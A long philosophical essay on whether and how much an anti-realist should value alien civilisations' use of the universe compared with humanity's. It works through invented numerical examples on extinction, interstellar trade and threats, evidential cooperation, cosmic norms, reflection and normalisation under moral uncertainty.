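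Another commenter replied that distrusting our best guess about aliens doesn't entitle us to count them as zero. That seems right, since setting a to 0 makes a cosmopolitan act exactly like a parochialist, and setting q to 0 assumes that nobody would replace us. Someone who has no idea whether humans or aliens would use a region better might more naturally set a equal to h. In the invented example, the loss from extinction would then be 10h, rather than the 30h she gets by leaving aliens out.

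Anthony DiGiovanni, who has criticised Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for reducing extinction risk, doubts that any argument about whether humans are better than aliens is robust, because we have only one species to study. People have extended moral concern from their tribes to other humans and partly to animals, but they have also built factory farms and committed genocide. DiGiovanni adds that a species whose values had nothing to do with ours would tend to produce less of what we value but also less of what we abhor, which would bring *a* closer to 0. He suspects this effect is small, because terrible things may be fairly simple to produce.

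How much our ignorance of a matters depends on the evaluator's standard. Suppose a could be anywhere between −1 and 1. If she values a human region at 0.9, extinction lowers the universe's value by between 7 and 47, so she can be sure that it makes the universe worse. The same is true for anyone whose h is above two thirds, and if a were far below −1, the loss would only be larger. If h is 0.05, the loss is between −18.5 and 21.5, and she can't tell from this range whether human survival improves the universe.

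A fussy person can narrow the range if she has reason to think that aliens would also miss her target. Extinction is still a loss as long as a is below 0.075, or one and a half times h. But a small chance that aliens would do extremely well could raise a above 0.075. If alien regions have a 10% chance of being perfect and a 90% chance of scoring 0.01, a is 0.109, and the loss from extinction is 1.5 − 2.18 = −0.68, which is a gain. Before accepting this result, she should ask whether humans have a similar chance of doing extremely well. If they also have a 10% chance of perfection, h rises from 0.05 to 0.145, and extinction is again a loss, of 2.17.

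She may decide that she can't justify any particular probabilities. She would then have no settled view on whether preventing extinction makes the distant future better, though she would still have the ordinary reasons to want the people around her to live. The gain from perfecting the human future is easier to estimate, because 30(1 − h) doesn't depend on a. DiGiovanni likewise thinks our uncertainty favours improving future lives over changing the probability of extinction. The anti-realist still needs to know what would count as an improvement by her standard, and whether the effects of anything she does now could last long enough to bring it about.

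## Should someone who values only human-like futures still give weight to alien goals?

A parochialist gives alien regions no value, but she could still have a reason to let the Stackers have some cubes. People often promote goals they don't share because they get something in return. A teetotal shopkeeper, for example, sells whisky because her customers want it and she wants their money.

### What each side can gain from trade

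Suppose humans and Stackers hold 50 regions each, and each side cares only about its own goals. If they keep apart and each side uses its own regions perfectly, each gets a value of 50 by its own standard.

Now suppose that one way of using a region serves both. Humans could live in the Stackers' concrete cubes if the Stackers let them add doors and plumbing. The Stackers would prefer solid cubes and the humans would prefer some variety, so each side thinks this mixed use is 80% as good as its own best use. If they use all 100 regions this way, each side gets

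100 × 0.8 = 80.

Humans gain 30 without caring about cubes, and the Stackers gain 30 without caring about people.

If the mixed use served each side only 50% as well as its own best use, each would get 50, the same as before. At 40%, both would do better using their regions separately. A use that serves the two sides unequally can still help if the two percentages add up to more than 100. Suppose cubes with very large windows are 90% as good as the best use for humans but only 20% as good for Stackers. If the two sides build these in 56 regions and solid cubes in the other 44, humans get 50.4 and the Stackers get 11.2 + 44 = 55.2.

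Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill's sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, calls such mixed uses "hybrid goods". The essay is about groups of people with different moral views, but much of it applies to aliens too. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Groups can also gain by dividing up resources. People who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take every other galaxy humans can reach. Both would get nearly everything they want. An easygoing parochialist is also easy to trade with, because aliens could satisfy her almost completely by leaving her a few galaxies.

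A fussy parochialist with a linear view has less to gain from compromise. Forethought thinks that if both sides have linear views and each wants a very particular arrangement of matter, a compromise is unlikely to serve them much better than keeping their own resources. For example, someone who wants the best possible experience from every kilogram would get little value from a concrete cube with plumbing.

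Similar values don't guarantee good trades either. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either might gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. By the same reasoning, someone who values only human lives might do better with the Gardeners, who could grow their moss on human roofs, than with the Cousins, who would want the houses for their own children.

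The terms of a trade depend on what each side already has. Suppose humans hold 90 regions and the Stackers 10. The Stackers put all 10 of theirs to the 80% mixed use, and humans add x of their own. Then

humans get (90 − x) + 0.8(x + 10) = 98 − 0.2x

Stackers get 0.8(x + 10) = 8 + 0.8x.

Humans gain if x is below 40, and the Stackers gain if it is above 2.5. If humans bargain hard and contribute only 3 regions, the Stackers end up with 10.4, barely more than they started with. If the Stackers hold no regions, they have nothing to offer and get no cubes.

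### Threats

Civilisations that can trade can also threaten each other. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, and Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

The Masters could do the same to a parochialist by threatening to create miserable humans. Threatening to create miserable aliens would work on a cosmopolitan but not on a parochialist, so an enemy has more ways to influence someone who cares about more kinds of creature.

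A few threats that somebody carries out could cost more than trade had gained. Suppose humans and their partners put 99 regions to the 80% mixed use, but someone fills the last region with human misery so intense that it counts as −50. The human total is then

99 × 0.8 − 50 = 29.2,

which is less than the 50 that humans would have had with no trade at all. Forethought warns that on many moral views, threats could destroy most of the future's value even if carrying them out took only a small share of resources. Decent civilisations could also lose most of what they own by giving in to threats that they would never make themselves.

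Forethought isn't sure that every side would accept a legal system that prevented such threats, or that the system would last. There is little public writing about these threats, partly because publicity might make them more common, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the subject in depth. They think that if civilisations could prevent threats, compromise would lead to a mostly great future on every kind of view they consider except linear ones.

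Soares is fairly optimistic about relations between advanced species. He expects them to have equally good technology by the time they meet, and to find that they gain more from trade than from a long war. That might deter the Masters from invading human territory, but they could carry out a threat without leaving their own.

### Cooperation with aliens we will never meet

Most alien civilisations are probably too far away to trade with or threaten us. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that we can still cooperate with some of them.

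He starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some decision theorists think that a player facing a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because this makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many civilisations that reason much as we do but want different things. Taking their values into account makes it more likely that they take ours into account.

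Suppose there are Stackers in a galaxy we can never reach. They care about cubes everywhere, and the parochialist cares about human-like life everywhere. Humans could build some cubes here, and the Stackers could leave some planets there to a human-like species. Each side would give up 10 units by its own standard to provide 30 by the other's. Let p be the chance that the Stackers give if humans give, and q the chance that they give if humans don't. Giving is worthwhile for humans if

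30p − 10 > 30q,

or in other words if p − q is more than one third.

Under evidential decision theory, p can be higher than q because our choice is evidence about how similar reasoners choose. Gloor (2017) explains in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* that two reasoners who follow the same procedure in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions. The situations need to match only in ways that affect the decision, such as what each side stands to gain, and not in details like the color of each player's button.

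Neither side has to check what the other did, since the argument depends only on how both sides reason. Humans might even have reason to help a species that could never help them, because if they do, other civilisations are more likely to help humans without getting anything back.

This idea is now usually called "evidential cooperation in large worlds", or ECL. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden (2023) concludes that people who accept it should care more about the goals of evolved aliens, at least those that concern the whole universe. But they should give alien goals less weight than their own, because our choices are better evidence about civilisations that share our values. He would be surprised if a random alien species' values deserved more than half the weight of ours.

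The earlier example, in which extinction costs the easygoing parochialist 27 and aliens reclaim 20 of humanity's 30 regions, shows the effect on her priorities. Suppose she gives alien goals half the weight of her own, and aliens satisfy those goals 90% as well as possible. The loss is then

27 − 20 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18.

She still thinks alien regions have no final value, but she acts as if each were worth 0.45. Survival remains her priority, and Finnveden also considers the effect on extinction risk minor.

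Promoting the goals of aliens we know nothing about is hard. Finnveden suggests that they probably prefer more space to less, and cooperative neighbours to quarrelsome ones. He would leave most of the details to people in the future, who will know more about what other civilisations value and will decide how to use the galaxies.

### Would the Stackers really reason like us?

A causal decision theorist rejects the argument. Nothing we do can affect the distant Stackers, so she treats p and q as equal and concludes that building cubes for them wastes 10 units.

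Someone who accepts evidential decision theory can still doubt that p is much higher than q. The Stackers evolved separately and may make decisions very differently from us. If p − q were only 0.05, humans should give up 10 units only if the Stackers could provide more than 200 in return. The civilisations that reason most like us may also be the ones that already share our values, and we gain nothing by asking them to promote those. Discussing a version of this worry about humans with different values, Finnveden guesses that a person's choice is at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share her values as about people who do. For aliens he gives only the upper limit of a half.

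The argument also depends on what kind of parochialist she is. Distant aliens could do a great deal for her if she cares about human-like values wherever they occur. But if she cares only about the descendants of people on Earth, the aliens can do nothing for her, so she has no reason of this kind to build cubes for them.

Knowing what the aliens did can also weaken the argument. Finnveden points out that people who use evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned about. If humans found out that the Stackers had already spared those planets, building cubes would no longer be evidence that the Stackers had done so.

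Finnveden calls his conclusions speculative. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists research on ECL up to 2025, though the centre doesn't currently prioritize this research.

### If we had been in their place

Paul Christiano developed another argument for generosity while asking what kind of AI would be an acceptable successor to humanity. He starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people who can offer him little in return, largely because he would have wanted their help if their positions were reversed. For similar reasons, he would be uneasy about the people of Earth mistreating the people of Alpha Centauri.

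A parochialist may not feel this unease, but she might still wish that both species had agreed to be generous before either knew which would be stronger. Suppose one species will get 100 regions and the other none, with equal chances. A rule would make the winner give the loser 10. If value is linear, the rule makes no difference to a species' prospects, because it expects 50 regions either way. But suppose that a species with x regions achieves x / (x + 1) of what it wants, so that its first few regions matter most. Without the rule, its expected value is

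½ × 100/101 + ½ × 0 = 0.495.

With the rule, it is

½ × 90/91 + ½ × 10/11 = 0.949.

An easygoing parochialist would therefore have wanted the rule. But she now knows that humans won, and that keeping to the rule means giving up 10 regions. Some decision theorists think she should keep to it anyway, because she should follow the policy she would have chosen before she knew who won. Others think that what she would have chosen is irrelevant now.

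Christiano also tries to persuade people who reject that kind of decision theory. He imagines that each civilisation can either accept a 10% risk of extinction or simulate the evolution of another species and hand its own planet over to them. If every civilisation gave its planet away, each would receive another, which Christiano thinks would be better for everyone than running the risk. But a selfish civilisation would accept a new planet and keep its old one, so a generous civilisation should first test whether the simulated species would give its planet away. No species could then be sure that it wasn't itself a simulation being tested, so even a causal decision theorist would have a selfish reason to be generous.

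Christiano knows this is bizarre and doesn't regard it as a practical plan. One reader pointed out that the test is circular. To find out whether a species is generous, we have to know how it would treat a third species, which depends on how it expects the third to treat a fourth. Predicting this without simulating whole civilisations might be very difficult.

The argument is most persuasive when each side could easily have been in the other's position. Christiano would find it extremely compelling if the other civilisation came from the same range of possible civilisations as ours. Evolved aliens may come fairly close to meeting that condition, but the argument still wouldn't justify generosity to a species that would have given us nothing.

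Another reader asked Christiano whether someone who values aliens directly, and also has strategic reasons to be nice to them, might count the same intuition twice. Christiano agreed that if decision theory turned out to explain the golden rule, the rule would be weaker evidence about what we value. So a parochialist who feels uneasy about mistreating the aliens of Alpha Centauri can say that her unease comes from wanting to follow a policy that would have protected humans, not from valuing alien lives for their own sake.

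### Must we share our stars equally?

A species could want help if it had nothing without wanting equal shares. Soares wouldn't give a third of our stars to a neighbour that had only a third as many as we do, unless humans had made some bargain across the different ways history could have gone. But such bargains have drawbacks. He guesses that each civilisation would keep what it got, and that their luck would even out across those histories.

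The formula for the easygoing parochialist supports him. If a species is equally likely to get 75 regions or 25, its expected value is 0.974. If the two species agreed in advance to take 50 each, it would be 0.980. Equal shares would therefore improve a species' prospects by less than 1%, whereas the rule that gave 10 regions to a species with nothing nearly doubled them. On a linear view, equal shares wouldn't improve its prospects at all. The parochialist therefore has much more reason to save a species from having nothing than to give an equal share to one that already has plenty. Someone who values fairness for its own sake might give more.

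### A cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that very powerful beings elsewhere may already have settled on rules for newcomers. The "cosmic host" is his term for whatever being or group has the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. He also thinks we would have reason to respect its norms and to make sure that any superintelligent AI we built did too.

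The host might influence us without coming here. It could predict how we will act and, depending on the prediction, give better or worse treatment to things we care about in its own territory. Some human-like creatures might live under its control, so a parochialist who cares about such creatures everywhere would then have a prudential reason to follow the host's norms.

Bostrom also offers moral reasons. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a strong passenger may have reason to leave it open even though he could force it shut. This gives a parochialist a reason to defer only if she already values such deference. Bostrom adds that if morality is objective, the host probably understands it better than we do, but that gives an anti-realist no reason to defer. Finally, he suggests that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. A parochialist could accept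 that definition and still ask why she should care about morality in that sense.

Nobody knows what the norms would be. Bostrom mentions several ways of dividing influence, such as one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, or extra votes for the powerful. He thinks we shouldn't simply insist on whichever seems fairest to us. The host might let each civilisation use some of its resources as it likes, which could be enough for an easygoing parochialist. Bostrom thinks most human goals are like hers, since we would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. Someone with a linear view would be indifferent between the two, and might be harder to get along with.

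In 2026, a critic listed five assumptions that the proposal depends on. Advanced civilisations must be rational in roughly our sense, able to coordinate across vast distances, and concerned about the cosmos as a whole. Their preferences must also give us reasons to act, and a superintelligent AI must be able to discover what those preferences are. Someone who gives each assumption a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 17% chance.

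The critic also points out that some civilisations might hide or not care what happens elsewhere, and that treaties between stars could take millennia to enforce. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort, the critic would call it domination, not a norm. That would weaken Bostrom's moral reasons but might strengthen his prudential ones, which a parochialist is most likely to accept. Even so, she can't do much to please a host whose wishes she doesn't know. Bostrom recommends humility, which the critic considers sensible but too vague to guide action.

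### Powerful aliens and weak ones

A parochialist with these reasons might treat aliens very well, but her good behaviour would depend on what they could do, or would have done, for the things she values. Soares guesses that many alien species would trade with us grudgingly and kill us if we were weaker. A parochialist who cared only about trade would have much the same attitude to them.

Respecting alien goals for the sake of trade differs most clearly from valuing alien flourishing when one species is powerful and another is weak. The ant-people can offer humans regions of space, but the Fuzzies have only one planet and nothing to trade. If the ant-people want to wipe out the Fuzzies, a parochialist who wants to trade with the ant-people has a reason to let them, whereas Soares would offer them resources to stop.

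Cooperation without contact might protect the Fuzzies, but only if powerful civilisations elsewhere wanted them protected. Finnveden similarly argues that a powerful AI with humans at its mercy would have this kind of reason to spare us only if someone far away cared about preserving young civilisations and preferred that to other uses of the same resources. The host's norms might also protect weak species, but if influence depended on power, the Fuzzies would have hardly any say in them. Christiano's argument gives a stronger reason to protect them, because we could once have been in their position, but it applies only if they would have been generous to us in that case.

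Giving weight to alien goals can even make things worse for some aliens. The Masters' slaves, for example, have no regions to trade. If the Masters offered humans 10 regions for help catching runaways, a strict parochialist would have a reason to accept, and the slaves' welfare would give them no reason to refuse.

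## What should someone do who is unsure which view is theirs?

The easygoing cosmopolitan and the fussy parochialist each know what they value, but most people are less certain. A woman might feel for the Cousins when she pictures their children, then find that she cares only about humans when she thinks about human history. If she were a moral realist, she could say that she doesn't yet know the moral truth. As an anti-realist, she thinks there is no such truth, so she needs another account of what she is unsure about.

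She can say that she is unsure of her idealised values, meaning the values she would endorse after reflection. If she is 70% confident that she is a cosmopolitan, she is predicting, with 70% confidence, that she would endorse cosmopolitanism after reflection. An expressivist can make this prediction because what a person would endorse is a matter of psychology. Philosophers dispute whether an expressivist can also be 70% confident in a moral theory, since expressivists deny that moral judgements describe anything.

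Gloor (2022) argues in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* that realists have a difficulty here too. Someone with only a vague grasp of the moral facts should also wonder whether there are any. A critic replied that we can be sure life on Earth had some origin without knowing what it was. That is true, but everyone agrees that life exists, whereas realists and anti-realists disagree about whether independent moral facts exist.

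Gloor explains in a later essay, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, that a question about idealised values may also have no single answer. Suppose a hundred copies of the woman reflect under slightly different conditions, and 70 become cosmopolitans while 30 become parochialists. Gloor would call her values "under-defined". She could know everything about herself, including how every copy turned out, and still not know which view was hers.

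### Different ways of reflecting

Joe Carlsmith is drawn to the idea that what matters to a person depends on her idealised values, but he doubts that each of us has a single set of them to discover.

Reflection can correct factual mistakes, as when a man in one of Carlsmith's examples learns that his new puppy is a robot without feelings. Carlsmith points out that people usually also want reflection to settle which of their desires and principles should give way when these conflict. The woman who feels for the Cousins and is loyal to humanity could know every fact about both species and still be torn.

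Carlsmith also imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist has to decide whether to read it as part of his reflection. Beforehand he would call the novel brainwashing, and afterwards he would say it had shown him a better way to live. A cosmopolitan could have the same worry about an epic of human history so moving that its readers lose interest in other species. The order of her experiences might matter too. If she read the epic before meeting the Cousins, she might find them dull, but if she had already lived among them, the epic might strike her as self-absorbed.

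A process that really gave her full information might turn her into someone she couldn't recognise. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrors. The light bouncing between them computes something he has no concepts for and that probably isn't conscious. This enlarged self warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has in effect become an alien. If our own idealised values could look like that, they might be as strange to us now as another species' values.

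She could use whichever process she now prefers. But she may be as torn about processes as she is about aliens, and her present preference could be one of the things that needs correcting. She can't ask her idealised self to recommend a process, because she has no idealised self until she has chosen one. It also isn't enough that the person who comes out of the process approves of it, because a machine that brainwashed people into wanting only paperclips could easily leave them grateful. So whatever she chooses, she uses some of her values to judge the rest. For example, she might trust calm more than passion, or simple principles more than strong intuitions.

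Practical details raise the same problem. Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat with an AI adviser and the means to run experiments on simulated copies of oneself. The woman would still have to decide whether to go alone and risk loneliness, or bring friends whose values might influence hers. The outside world would be paused during her stay, so nobody would need rescuing. If her compassion depends partly on a sense of urgency, she might come out caring less about the Masters' slaves.

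Carlsmith thinks some choices would be mistakes even for someone who is unsure. Hardly any of the people he might become would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be confident that devoting his life to it would be a mistake. Where his possible selves disagree, he suggests treating them as advisers whom he can overrule. When a friend was distressed by the thought that the friend's own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. On this view, people discover some of their values by reflecting and have to choose others.

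### Would reflection bring humans and aliens together?

If every way of reflecting led to the same values, an unsure anti-realist wouldn't need to choose between those ways, and aliens who reflected might reach the same values too. Anti-realism allows for this. The "convergent morality thesis" is that more than a tiny share of possible minds, including ours, would hold roughly the same values after reflection. The writer who proposed it thinks it is about 75% likely to be true, but says this estimate could easily change.

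The evidence is that humans who reflect often reach conclusions they can support with arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. If the proposer had to give someone control of the universe, the proposer would care less about that person's current moral views than about whether they would make a serious effort to work out what was right. A critic answered that this shows only that humans share some assumptions and ways of arguing. Pressure to conform might explain the agreement, and aliens we have never met have not been under that pressure.

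The proposer also considers two societies, one that ultimately values paperclips and one that ultimately values staples. Both might forbid stealing because it reduces production, but they would still want to fill a galaxy with different things. If human morality is similar, aliens could share our rules about theft but none of our ultimate goals. The proposer doubts that it is, and thinks our values have moved beyond their original function of helping humans multiply. Assuming they have, the proposer gives a 40% chance that even humans would end up with significantly different values from one another, a 15% chance that many humans would agree but aliens wouldn't, and a 45% chance that some aliens would agree with us too.

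Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is much less hopeful. Humans have done very little moral reflection so far, so our considerable agreement now is weak evidence that we would agree at the end of it. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres in any direction, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection makes that distance ten times as large.

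We can add aliens to this model by letting them start further away. If two walkers begin a distance d apart, and reflection adds s to the average squared distance between them, their typical distance afterwards is

√(d² + s).

Suppose that before any reflection, two humans are 1 apart, and a human and a Stacker are 100 apart. When s reaches 10,000, the distances are about 100 and 141. When s reaches a million, they are about 1,000 and 1,005, so the other human is almost as far away as the Stacker.

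If values change in a random walk, the advantage of a shared starting point gradually disappears. It would also disappear if something pulled every reflective mind towards the same values, since the Stackers would arrive there too. This helps to explain why Forethought and the proposer of the convergence thesis, who disagree about so much, both doubt that humans would converge while aliens didn't. A parochialist who expects humanity's idealised values to match her own needs humans to converge in this way. Still, 15% seems low, because humans' similar brains and social lives could keep their values fairly similar without affecting a Stacker's.

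Flight evolved more than once because air presents the same problem to any animal that might fly. Social life may also present similar problems to every social species, and lead many of them to rules against theft and murder. It is harder to see why they would all fill their galaxies with the same thing. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and, Forethought adds, about which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Choosing whatever experiences attract minds most strongly wouldn't settle the disagreement, because many people already value things that others find unpleasant, such as intense exercise and sad films.

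How much agreement the woman should hope for depends on how demanding she is. If she is an easygoing cosmopolitan, aliens who look after their young and avoid cruelty might do almost as well with a galaxy as humans would, and a modest amount of convergence would make such species more common. If she is fussy, aliens would have to agree with her about nearly everything to do that well.

### What if realism might be true?

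An anti-realist may not be certain that anti-realism is right. If it is wrong, thoughtful aliens might discover the moral truth too, and a galaxy shaped by their values might be as good as one shaped by human values.

Consider an easygoing parochialist who values a human region at 0.9 and an alien region at 0. She gives realism a 20% chance, and thinks that if it is true, both kinds of region are worth 0.5. Her averages are then

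human region: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

alien region: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

In the invented universe where aliens would reclaim 20 of humanity's 30 regions, she now counts extinction as a loss of 22.6, compared with 27 before. She still greatly prefers human regions, but she can no longer treat alien ones as worthless.

A cosmopolitan's valuation could go down. She may love the Clockmakers' symphonies, but if it is a moral truth that only felt welfare matters, music nobody hears is worth nothing. Aliens who know the moral truth might also ignore it. Forethought points out that on some realist views, a person can believe that an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it, so the Masters might accept that slavery is wrong and keep their slaves. On other realist views, moral beliefs always carry some motivation, so the Masters might deliberately avoid studying ethics.

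Some people wager on moral realism by acting as if it were certain, because they think their actions matter less if it is false. Gloor distinguishes two versions of this wager. The version based on moral facts outside the natural world seems to Gloor to beg the question. The version based on natural facts has some force, but only for people who don't already have firm moral convictions. Anyone who would care about alien suffering even without realism would give up something important to her by ignoring the possibility that realism is false.

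The parochialist also tacitly assumes in her calculation that one unit of objective value matters exactly as much as one unit of what she happens to care about, but nothing she believes about realism implies this.

### Averaging needs a common scale

The same problem arises when an anti-realist is unsure only about her own values. Suppose she is 70% confident that she is an easygoing cosmopolitan and 30% confident that she is a fussy parochialist. In the invented universe, avoiding extinction is worth 11 on the cosmopolitan view and 1.5 on the parochial one. Perfecting the human future is worth 3 and 28.5. Her averages are

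avoiding extinction: 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 8.15

perfecting the future: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 28.5 = 10.65.

Perfecting the future has the higher average value across the views, even though the view that is probably hers prioritizes survival. But these averages combine numbers from separate scales, and choices between gambles can't show how the scales compare. If she multiplied every number on the parochial view by ten, that view would still recommend the same choices, but it would count for ten times as much in the average.

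In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) examine ways to put different views on one scale. One method sets the range from worst to best to the same length on every view. For this choice, she could use the range from extinction to the best human future. That is 11 + 3 = 14 units on the cosmopolitan view and 1.5 + 28.5 = 30 on the parochial view. The cosmopolitan range is shorter because aliens would make good use of many of the regions humanity left behind. With both ranges set to 1, her averages become

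avoiding extinction: 0.7 × 11/14 + 0.3 × 1.5/30 = 0.565

perfecting the future: 0.7 × 3/14 + 0.3 × 28.5/30 = 0.435.

Survival now comes first, though only the scale has changed. On the original numbers, she would have to be more than 77% confident in the cosmopolitan view for survival to come first. With equal ranges, 61% is enough. For anyone whose confidence lies between those two figures, the answer depends on the scale.

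Forethought objects that equal ranges make the size of the universe matter too much. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this meant that the best possible future was over a billion times better than it had seemed. If the view's range has to stay the same length, any good of a familiar size now counts for less than a billionth of what it did before. It seems absurd that this discovery should lead someone to give the linear view almost no weight when choosing between such goods.

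Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalise variance across views, where variance measures how widely a view's values are spread around their average. They want each view to have an "equal say", which they define in two ways, and equalising variance is the only method they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both. Forethought describes a version that assigns fixed probabilities to possible outcomes.

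Suppose that extinction, ordinary survival and a perfected human future each have a one-in-three chance. Measured from extinction, they are worth 0, 11 and 14 on the cosmopolitan view, and 0, 1.5 and 30 on the parochial view. The standard deviations are about 6.0 and 13.8. If she equalises the variances by dividing each view's values by its standard deviation, ensuring survival scores 1.31 and perfecting the future scores 0.97. If extinction instead has a 20% chance and perfection only 1%, the standard deviations are about 4.4 and 2.9, and perfecting the future wins by 3.39 to 1.89. The parochial values now have a small spread because nearly all the likely outcomes are poor on that view, so equalising the variances magnifies the value of the one excellent outcome.

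She could also choose something that both views value and give it the same value on each. For example, she might feel that a region of ordinary human life would matter just as much to her whichever view turned out to be hers. It is worth 0.9 on the cosmopolitan view and 0.05 on the parochial one, so she would multiply all the parochial numbers by 18 to make the two equal.

| What she makes equal on the two views | Avoiding extinction | Perfecting the human future |
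|---|---|---|
| A perfectly used region | 8.15 | 10.65 |
| A region of ordinary human life | 15.8 | 156 |
| The range from extinction to the best human future | 0.565 | 0.435 |
| Variance, if the three outcomes are equally likely | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| Variance, if perfection has a 1% chance | 1.89 | 3.39 |

Philosophers disagree about whether any of these scales could be the right one, and several think comparisons between moral theories are never possible. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that its search for a principled method "in a certain sense" failed, because no candidate was clearly the best.

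An anti-realist can't hope, as a realist can, that some undiscovered moral fact determines the correct scale. She may not find "equal say" compelling either, because it is a rule of fairness between views, and she might see no reason to be fair to a view she will probably turn out not to hold. She could instead ask how much she would give up now for the sake of the person she would be if she held the fussy parochial view. Her answer would give her a scale, but it would be another value judgement that she could be unsure of.

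### Keeping the choice open

She might prefer to find out more before committing. Suppose she can devote her life either to survival or to perfecting the future, and she uses the scale with equal ranges. If she decides now, she picks survival, worth 0.565. If she first learned which view was hers, she would have a 70% chance of working on survival, for a value of 11/14, and a 30% chance of working on perfection, for a value of 28.5/30. That averages 0.835. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces what she can achieve by less than about 32%.

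This assumes that she will eventually reach an answer. If her values are under-defined, she could spend a third of her life reflecting and be no better placed to decide. Gloor warns that the feeling of having made arbitrary judgements may never go away. People who wait for it to pass may never practise forming their own views, and then take their lack of practice as a sign that it is still too early to form any. Reflection may also change values she would rather keep. Someone already sure that alien suffering matters has less to learn from open-ended reflection, and more to lose, than someone who has no idea.

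Humanity as a whole has a stronger case for waiting, since extinction would end its chance to decide. Forethought worries that the first generation with enough power might permanently impose values it had hardly thought about. People may also agree on a fair procedure more easily now, before they know what they would want after reflection, than later, when they know what they stand to lose. This caution would rule out destroying the Cousins' civilisation, because nobody could bring it back if humanity later decided it had been valuable. Leaving a galaxy empty is easier to reverse, as long as nobody else takes it.

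But aliens might settle some of humanity's 30 regions while humans are still deliberating. If they took ten, the easygoing cosmopolitan would lose only 10 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 1. The fussy parochialist would lose 0.5 if humans would otherwise have run those regions in the ordinary way, and 10 if deliberation would have led humans to run them perfectly. The woman doesn't know which of these people she is, so she can't be sure how much she would lose by delaying.

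Someone who is unsure which view is hers can still make some decisions now. If humans could free the Masters' slaves with little sacrifice, she would be delighted if she became a cosmopolitan, and would have no strong reason to object if she became a parochialist. If she puts this off until she is certain about everything else, the slaves will suffer most of the harm from the delay.
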